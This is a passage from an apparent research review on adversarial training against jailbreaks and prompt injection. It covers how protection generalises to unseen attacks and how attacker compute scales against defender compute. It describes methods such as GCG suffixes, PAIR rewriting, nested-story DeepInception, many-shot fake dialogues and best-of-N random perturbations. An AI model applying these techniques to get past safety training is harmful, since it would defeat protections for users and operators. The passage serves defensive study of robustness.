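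*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. DirectRefusal's results appear to conflict with that finding, perhaps because its examples all used the same short sentence as their reasoning. Repeating that sentence a thousand times may have taught the model to stop reasoning on other problems too.

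## Whether the gains reach attacks absent from the training data

A developer with room for 1,000 adversarial examples could use 1,000 variants of one attack or 100 variants of each of ten. For the book club's assistant, the first set might contain only role-play requests, while the second might also include requests in code, in Zulu or inside a crossword clue. The first set gives the model more practice against role-play, but the second covers more of what users might try. The better choice depends on how much training against some attacks improves robustness to others.

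Researchers call attacks "unseen" whether they closely resemble the training data or differ greatly from it. A test attack may only reword a training attack, or it may use a longer search, another search method or another part of the prompt. It may also work on a different principle.

### New wording and changed versions

Changing how an attack words its prompts can expose failures that the original version missed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tests this with PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The paper tries three sets of instructions for the rewriting model. Against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, but 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of the three. Running three versions also gives the attacker more attempts, so the new wording may not explain the whole difference.

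In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could block an attack and its variations after seeing only a few examples. They studied six jailbreak methods and three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). The safeguard classifier Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts to each model. For each method, they had Llama 3.1 70B generate 1,000 imitations of a few successful jailbreaks, each aimed at a harmful request other than the original's.

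They then tested the defences on new prompts from the same attack methods and on changed versions of those methods. For example, the encoded attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers in training and Morse code in the changed version. The changed version of PAIR added translated words, misspellings and random characters.

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best of the five defences compared. With one observed jailbreak per method, it cut the average ASR by 99.6% on the original versions and by 93.6% on the changed ones. This left 0.4% and 6.4% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, a sixteenfold difference. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well on the original versions but lost much more of their effect on the changed ones, probably because small changes in spelling or format can defeat a fixed pattern.

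The fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks with no imitations and about 1.3% with 1,000 per method, averaged over original and changed versions. Peng and colleagues repeated the examples in the smaller sets until every set was the same size, so the classifier trained for equally long each time and the improvement must have come from distinct examples. The WildJailbreak experiments lacked this control. But each imitation brought a new harmful request as well as new wording, so it is unclear which helped. More imitations also roughly halved the ASRs of the text-matching rules and a simpler classifier, but hardly improved a defence that added protective text to the user's prompt.

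The generating model's capability mattered less than the number of imitations. Among generators of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, replacing the weakest with the strongest lowered the fine-tuned classifier's ASR by about 40%, though the trend was uneven. Going from no imitations to 1,000 had lowered it by 89%. The other defences gained little from better generators. Peng and colleagues suggest that a generator's safety training may interfere with writing jailbreaks.

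Refusals of ordinary chatbot queries rose only slightly. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, but they did not test harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, where over-refusal would be most likely.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) later used examples in the prompt instead of training. Its system stores examples of how to handle known attacks and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. Adding four examples brought the average ASR across Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models below 10%. The system relies on examples of the same type of attack, so it helps less with new types.

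### A stronger version of the same attack

Howe and colleagues found that adversarially training classifiers with GCG also protected them against a stronger version of GCG, at every model size they tested.

An attacker can also strengthen GCG by letting it add a longer suffix to the prompt. Training on long suffixes is slow, but Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the suffix length needed in training grows only with the square root of the attacker's suffix length.

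Their proof concerns a much simpler task than refusing harmful requests. A prompt contains N worked examples of a linear relationship between a list of d numbers, x, and a result, y. A model has to predict y for a new x. The attacker appends M further examples and may shift each x by a distance of up to ε. M therefore plays the part of the suffix length. Up to constant factors, the trained model's error under attack is at most

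d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and testing. Only the last term depends on them, and it can also be written as

N²·(√M_test / M_train)⁴.

It stays the same if the training length, M_train, grows in proportion to the square root of the attack length, M_test, so doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in the attack length.

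The proof assumes a single-layer transformer with none of the usual non-linear steps. The model must start from a particular kind of initial state, train for an unlimited time, and minimise an upper bound on the real training loss. The proof also requires that the suffixes aren't much longer than the original prompt and that ε is of the order of √d. The result is only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could follow a different curve. Because the constants are unknown, a developer can't use the formula to work out how many tokens to train on.

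Fu and colleagues then trained five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On all five models, GCG's attack success rate (ASR) had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the ASR by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes. Training with 50-token suffixes took about 50% longer than with 20-token suffixes, for example 20.4 hours instead of 13.8 on Vicuna-7B.

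These correlations are good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but weaker evidence for the square root. If longer attacks succeed more often and longer training suffixes prevent more of them, the plain ratio M_test / M_train would also correlate with the ASR. To test the square root, researchers would have to compare how well different formulas fit the data.

### A different method

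Howe and colleagues tested classifiers trained only on GCG attacks against BEAST, a different search method that may find suffixes GCG would not. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step. It doesn't need the model's gradients and is weaker than GCG. The classifiers also became more resistant to BEAST, and the improvement had not levelled off by the end of training. Protection against BEAST rose in proportion to protection against GCG, so larger models had no special advantage.

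Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. In another test, the training attack added ten random tokens and kept trying new ones until it succeeded or used up its budget. This training cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that a small model can use simple defences to bring the success rate down from almost 100%, while a larger model needs more sophisticated ones to push it below 50%. If so, the attack's initial success rate on each model may explain the difference as much as model size does.

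Fu and colleagues tested their GCG-trained chat models against four other suffix attacks. In most cases, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN hardly ever worked after the training. The attack success rates of BEAST and GCQ followed the square-root relation on only some of the models, but stayed at or below 50% on the rest. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers might need to train on several attacks.

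The strength of the training attacks can matter even when they all come from one method. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, started from Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection whose training injections follow a fixed template. The latest adaptive attacks had broken it more than 95% of the time. The researchers instead trained on injections optimised by PAIR, using the best of 240 candidates. This reduced attack success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 across three other adaptive attacks. Two also refine injections by search, and the third uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

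The protection did reach methods absent from training, though unevenly, given the wide range. Chen and colleagues further reduced ASRs by factors of 2.4 to 4.6 by changing the training objective. The usual objective, DPO, discourages the trained model from moving too far from the original model's insecure behaviour on injected prompts. Their objective instead uses the original model's behaviour on the same prompts without the injections as the reference. With both changes, the highest ASR under the three attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

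### A different place in the prompt

Howe and colleagues also kept the GCG attack but moved the adversarial tokens away from the end of the text, where they had been in training. When the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection. Smaller models improved more slowly as training continued, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model size was reliably protected.

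The researchers used only one random seed when they tested the attack at the start of the text. Changing the first tokens means recomputing everything after them, so the search takes a lot of compute. A single run could misjudge an individual model, but chance is less likely to explain a failure that appeared at every model size.

The classifiers may have partly learned to discount whatever text came last. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly argues that defences against prompt injection may rely on the position of a piece of text, particular tokens or an unfamiliar topic. A model that relies on position could miss attacks placed elsewhere and mishandle harmless text that appears where attacks usually appeared in training.

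An injection's position is one of the easier things to vary in training data. Meta-SecAlign's developers, for instance, put each training injection at the beginning or end of a document with equal probability.

### A different kind of attack

Fu and colleagues also tested two of their GCG-trained models on two attacks that add no optimised suffix: PAIR and DeepInception, which uses nested stories. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests after training with suffixes of different lengths.

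| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes of odd tokens helped a lot against both PAIR and DeepInception, and it stopped DeepInception completely. But training on suffixes longer than five tokens gave no steady further improvement against PAIR, so strengthening the training attack apparently could not replace training on examples of persuasive rewriting.

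Some of this protection may come from general caution, since a model that refused every nested story would also reduce DeepInception's success rate to 0%. Fu and colleagues checked their models' usefulness with AlpacaEval, and scores fell somewhat but stayed close to or above the reference model's. But AlpacaEval can miss such caution, as the WildJailbreak experiments showed.

The models trained with WildJailbreak, ReSI and GPT-Red's attacks also had only partial protection against unfamiliar attacks. A detector described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which spots attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, did far better. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and on average the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. However, attacks in all four families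 have the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognise that goal whatever the method. A general chatbot has to recognise a much wider range of harmful goals.

### More variants or more kinds of attack

Training on a new kind of attack can lower the overall ASR more than training on many more variants of familiar kinds. In an example with invented numbers, attackers use ten kinds of attack equally often, and a model has trained on five of them. Attacks of those five kinds succeed 2% of the time and the others 40%, so the overall ASR is 21%. Training on ten times as many variants of the same five kinds would cut the 2% to 0.8% under WildJailbreak's power law, but the overall ASR would only fall to 20.4%. Adding a sixth kind instead would lower it to 17.2%.

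The extra variants might also help against the kinds of attack missing from the training data. If they cut the attack success rate on those from 40% to 30%, the overall rate would fall to 15.4%, and the extra variants would be the better choice. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether more examples of known attacks protect against unknown ones.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the gains do reach attacks absent from the training data. They trained their four chat models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles of jailbreak and tested them on other styles. Training on more styles sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. They note that this contradicts earlier work by the HarmBench team.

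They do not state in their main text how many examples they used with each number of styles, so it is hard to tell how well the experiment separates the effect of more styles from the effect of more examples. The training and test styles were also partly related. One test style came from ReNeLLM, a method that places a request inside another task, and two of the training styles were other versions of ReNeLLM.

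Over-refusal may also have inflated the apparent benefit of more data. In a separate series of training runs, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two of the models on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused up to 35% of harmless prompts on one test and 70% on a harder one. A model that refuses this often would resist many unseen attacks even if it had learned nothing specific about them. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable, so over-refusal can't explain every gain from more data.

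*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports results suggesting that training on more varied attacks helps a model resist unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained models to draft an answer, check it for safety and then respond. They trained one version on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples and another on about 80,000 examples, which included three further jailbreak methods. The second version was more resistant to TAP and ReNeLLM, two methods absent from both training sets.

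The second training set was also 27% larger. Under WildJailbreak's power law, the extra data would prevent only about 9% of the remaining successful attacks, though the law may not apply to this method. TAP extends PAIR, one of the three added methods, so part of the gain may have come from training on a similar attack.

In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), training on three types of harmful prompt together made almost no difference compared with training on each type alone. The method chooses a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and adjusts how strongly each one acts.

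| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.58% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18% | 11.44% |

Training on plain requests alone was enough here, but it did little against jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak experiments. Adjusting a few attention heads may mainly strengthen refusals that a model has already learned, in which case almost any harmful prompt would work as training data. The WildJailbreak model had not learned such refusals. The averages also include attacks of the types used in training, so they may hide differences on unseen types.

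Automatic generation can increase the number of examples faster than their variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) used embeddings to measure how much an attacking model's prompts for the same harmful request differed in meaning. Over three training runs, the average distance between prompts fell by 35% to 40%, although the attacks still worked. Most prompts were still not near-copies of each other. All three runs used the same set of harmful requests, so results might differ for other requests.

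None of these experiments clearly holds the number of distinct examples constant while varying the number of attack types and testing on types left out of training. Rapid Response comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of examples, and its results are good evidence that generating many distinct variants helps block a known attack and its modifications. For unfamiliar attacks, the variety of attack types probably matters more than the number of examples once a model has trained on a few thousand. Adding more WildJailbreak examples continued to help against its own tactics but not against "Do Anything Now" prompts, and training on longer GCG suffixes did not help against PAIR.

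Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' result is the main reason to doubt that the gains reach unseen attacks. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on 10,000 examples each, drawn from one, three or ten kinds of attack, and compare them on kinds that none had seen. They would also need to measure how often each copy refuses harmless prompts that resemble attacks, since a copy that simply refused more often could otherwise appear to generalise best.

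## What the gains are worth when attackers also spend more

Most of the experiments so far kept the attacker's budget fixed while the defender trained on more examples. Real attackers can respond to a more robust model by searching for longer, trying more often or using a better attacking model. The value of more training then depends on how much it increases the resources attackers need to succeed.

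### The cost of a 2% success rate

Howe and colleagues measured this on their classifiers. At successive stages of adversarial training, they estimated how much compute GCG needed on a single text to reach an ASR of 2%. GCG works in whole steps and rarely lands on exactly 2%, so they interpolated between steps. They then plotted the attacker's compute, A, against the compute the defender had spent on adversarial training, D, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means that

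A is proportional to D^s.

At a slope of 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. If the slope were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute the attacker needs, because 4^0.5 = 2. Quadrupling the compute the attacker needs would take 16 times as much training compute. If both sides quadrupled their compute, the attacker would have twice the compute needed for an ASR of 2%, so the ASR would rise.

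The slopes were below 1 for every model size, but Howe and colleagues do not list the exact values, so 0.5 is only an example. The defender was at a greater disadvantage when the test used a different attack from the one used in training, or put the adversarial tokens in a different place.

A slope below 1 does not mean that the attacker spends less in total, because the defender trains the model once, while A is the amount spent attacking one text. A spammer who wants to get 10,000 different emails past the filter has to spend A 10,000 times, unless one attack works on many of them.

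#### Why larger models helped the defender

For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack. In the earlier example, a model that is ten times larger needs half as many rounds, so its adversarial training takes five times as much compute. Each GCG step runs the larger model, so an attack with the same number of steps takes ten times as much. The attacker's compute therefore doubles relative to the defender's, even though the larger model is less compute-efficient to train. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack, although Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers.

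Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and their conclusion depends on attacks that need more compute as the target grows. A jailbreak that a person writes by hand, or that an attacker finds on a small model and reuses on a large one, need not take more compute as the target grows.

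The comparison also leaves out pretraining, which takes ten times as much compute for a Pythia model ten times larger. Counting that compute would cancel the defender's advantage in the example. A developer who builds the larger model for its abilities can reasonably ignore it, but Howe and colleagues point out that those abilities also make the model a more attractive target. They also suggest that finding training attacks with less compute could improve the slopes for the defender.

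### Delaying an attack or slowing its growth

Howe and colleagues also fitted a curve to the ASR as the attacker spends more:

ρ = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a),

where ρ is the ASR and κ is the attack compute. The odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), are then 10^b·κ^a. While the ASR is low, it grows roughly as a power law with exponent a. When it is close to 100%, the failure rate shrinks as a power law with the same exponent.

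A defence can lower b, a or both. The table shows the effect of each with invented values, starting from a = 1 and b = −2.

| Attack compute (arbitrary units) | Before training | b lowered to −3 | a lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If b is lowered, the attacker needs ten times as much compute to reach any given ASR, but the odds of success still grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. Lowering a makes the odds grow more slowly, so the model's advantage over the original increases as the attacker uses more compute. In this example, lowering b protects better below 100 units of compute, and lowering a protects better above that.

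At 100 units, both defences have an ASR of 9.1%. Testing a model before and after training at a single attack budget therefore cannot show which of the two has changed. Most measurements of adversarial training, including the WildJailbreak curve, use a single budget.

A delay can still be long, because lowering b by 1 multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 10^(1/a), which is 10 when a is 1 and 100 when a is 0.5.

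Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models generally had a lower *a* under GCG on four of the six tasks, and size made little difference on the other two. Under the BEAST attack on the spam task, larger models had a higher *a*.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model tends to continue the pattern, and the attacker can put in more effort by adding examples. The paper tested whether safety training raises the number of examples the attack needs or slows the rise in its success as examples are added. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

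They measured the model's loss on a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. With n examples in the prompt, the average loss followed

loss = C·n^(−α) + K.

Ordinary safety training raised C, which made the harmful answer less likely at the start, but it did not reduce α, so each further example helped the attacker as much as before.

Training aimed at this attack had the same effect. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it with up to 30. In another, they used reinforcement learning and included many-shot attacks among the training prompts. C rose in both cases and α stayed about the same. The result was qualitatively the same even when attacks made up half of the reinforcement learning prompts, so a larger share of adversarial data did not slow the rate at which the attack became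 more effective with more examples.

The delay may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the loss down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

If α were 0.2, a value invented for illustration, doubling C would multiply the number of examples by 32. Anil and colleagues accept that this might suffice for models with limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). But they found that combining the attack with another jailbreak could undo some of the delay. The longest context windows also grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

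Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Howe and colleagues found the opposite trend, which favours the defender, so the long-run effect of size may depend on the attack.

#### A later attempt to flatten the curve

Training did flatten the curve in a later experiment. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot attacks paired with safe responses, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

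One test used examples of an assistant insulting the user. On a logarithmic plot of loss against the number of examples, the slope was −0.013 before training and 0.001 afterwards. Extra examples therefore no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became flat or slightly positive on two of three sets of harmful questions. With 48 examples in the prompt, the trained model gave almost no harmful answers. It refused fewer harmless requests than before training on a test of over-refusal.

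The length of the training attacks may explain why this result differs from the earlier one. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested with at most 48 examples. Their model may have learned to resist attacks of the lengths it had seen, and the curve could start falling again on longer attacks. They also used a different and probably much smaller model.

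On the third set of harmful questions, the slope was still −0.011 after training. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they give for the model, but Meta lists 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1. A test at that length would show whether the training made the attack improve more slowly as examples are added, or only raised the number of examples it needs to start working.

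### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studies an attack that makes random changes to a request and counts it as a success if any of N versions draws a harmful response. It fits the results with

−log(ASR) = c·N^(−β).

Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, −log(ASR) is close to the share on which they have not yet succeeded, so under the formula this share shrinks as a power law. The exponent β was similar for many models, while c varied widely. This would suggest that models differ mostly in how long they delay the attacker.

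There were exceptions from the start. Attackers' results against GPT-4o seemed to improve faster than a power law would predict, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B did not follow one. In a LessWrong discussion, *best of n jailbreaking*, a commenter notes that circuit breaking, a defence that interferes with a model's internal representation of harmful content, seems to have changed the exponent slightly.

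#### Unequal difficulty

Under the repeated-attempt formula, the share of equally hard requests on which every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Differences in difficulty between requests can slow the decline enough to make it look like a power law.

Suppose a third of the requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a third on 1% and a third on 0.1%, for an average of 3.7%. The table compares the share of these requests that have still not succeeded with the share in a set where every request succeeds on 3.7% of attempts.

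| Attempts | Holding out, equal difficulty | Holding out, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 69% | 75% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 12% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 0.002% |

Attacks succeed on the easy requests first, and the harder ones keep the curve from falling quickly. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the curve for the unequal set resembles a slow power law. Eventually only the hardest third is left, and the curve then drops exponentially because those requests are all equally hard.

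This affects how much a developer gains from training. Suppose training cuts the per-attempt success rate on the easiest third of requests from 10% to 1% and leaves the others unchanged. After ten attempts, the ASR is 6.7% instead of 25%. After 1,000 attempts, it is about 88% with or without the training, because attacks succeed on nearly all of the easiest third in either case. To slow a persistent attacker, training has to make the success rate on the hardest requests even lower.

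#### Three accounts from 2026

Researchers disagree about which curve describes real models. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) cites work by Feng et al. (2026) in which the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution. This distribution includes enough very hard requests to produce an exact power law. Feng et al. used it to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts from the first 100.

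Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that either a power law or exponential growth can occur. In their model, the share of requests that hold out after many attempts is roughly

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the decline is a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. An attack can turn the first case into the second by making every request less safe. On Llama 3.2 3B, the chance of a safe response was close to 100% for most requests without an attack, but around 90% under GCG. At 90%, the chance of getting 100 safe responses in a row is less than 0.003%. Halder and colleagues observed that, under attack, ASR grew near-exponentially for weaker models but stayed close to a power law for a stronger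 one.

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential growth. In tests of up to 10,000 attempts on 400 harmful requests, the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred. Biroli's model assumes a log-normal distribution of difficulty, with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. Fitted to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen models, it predicted the share of requests for which every attempt had failed, at up to 10,000 attempts, to within about 5% to 23%, depending on the judge and the Qwen model. A power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

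In this account, the exponential drop comes from the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one. Biroli checked this on random subsets of the requests. The drop began after more attempts in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the size of the test set and not on the model.

The judge's false positives can also produce an exponential curve, because they give every request a minimum rate of apparent success. A human audit of one model's responses found that only 14% of the responses that Biroli's main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter second judge. Even the hardest request appeared to succeed after about 100 attempts with the main judge, compared with an estimated 20,000 with the stricter one, based on the fitted model.

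Biroli's evidence against a fixed exponent is good for the models tested, but most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Biroli's framework does not cover attacks such as GCG that improve step by step, and Halder and colleagues saw exponential growth with prompts from GCG. Both accounts could be right about different attacks. Repeating the GCG tests with many more requests would help settle this, because if the exponential drop began at the same number of attempts, the size of the test set could not be the cause.

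For now, a developer should be careful about using a hundred attempts to predict what happens after a hundred thousand.

### Better attacks and better attackers

An attacker can also switch to a more effective method. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using large-budget attacks adapted to each defence. They broke most of the defences, many of which had ASRs close to zero in their original evaluations. This shows that a low ASR against fixed attacks is poor evidence about an attacker who adapts, as Shi and colleagues had found with Gemini. The result does not measure how much additional training data helps, because few of these defences consisted only of adversarial training.

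Attack success also depends on how capable the attacking model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) paired many attacking models with many targets. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer with the most capable model therefore has some protection from attackers limited to weaker ones. That protection fades as better models become available to everyone, even if the deployed model stays the same. The finding also helps explain why OpenAI built GPT-Red from its best model, since a weaker attacker might have missed vulnerabilities that later ones could find.

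### When a higher cost is enough

Defenders can argue that making attacks harder is enough. GCG needs the model's gradients, so Howe and colleagues' attacker had full access to the model and could run it as often as the budget allowed. Someone attacking a hosted service usually cannot get the gradients and pays for each query. The company can also limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

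Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads the company to close the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

If d is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, an attacker with one account has a 17% chance of success when p is 1%. If training reduces p to 0.1%, that chance falls to 2%, and the attacker would need about 35 accounts instead of four for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With unlimited attempts and no monitoring, the attacker would eventually succeed in both cases, so training would only cause a delay.

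Limits on access can also block an attack directly. Anil and colleagues note that the basic many-shot attack needs API access, because consumer apps such as ChatGPT do not let users insert invented conversation histories. Limiting prompt length restricts how many examples an attacker can use, but it also makes the model less useful.

This reply does not apply to models whose weights are public, because anyone can run them privately and make unlimited attempts. It is also weaker when one success has lasting value. An attacker who obtains dangerous instructions can copy them, and one who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests can share it, which spreads the effort of finding it over everyone who uses it. A prompt injection, by contrast, usually has to work on a particular user's assistant before the company notices and blocks it, so even a few days' delay can prevent much of the harm.
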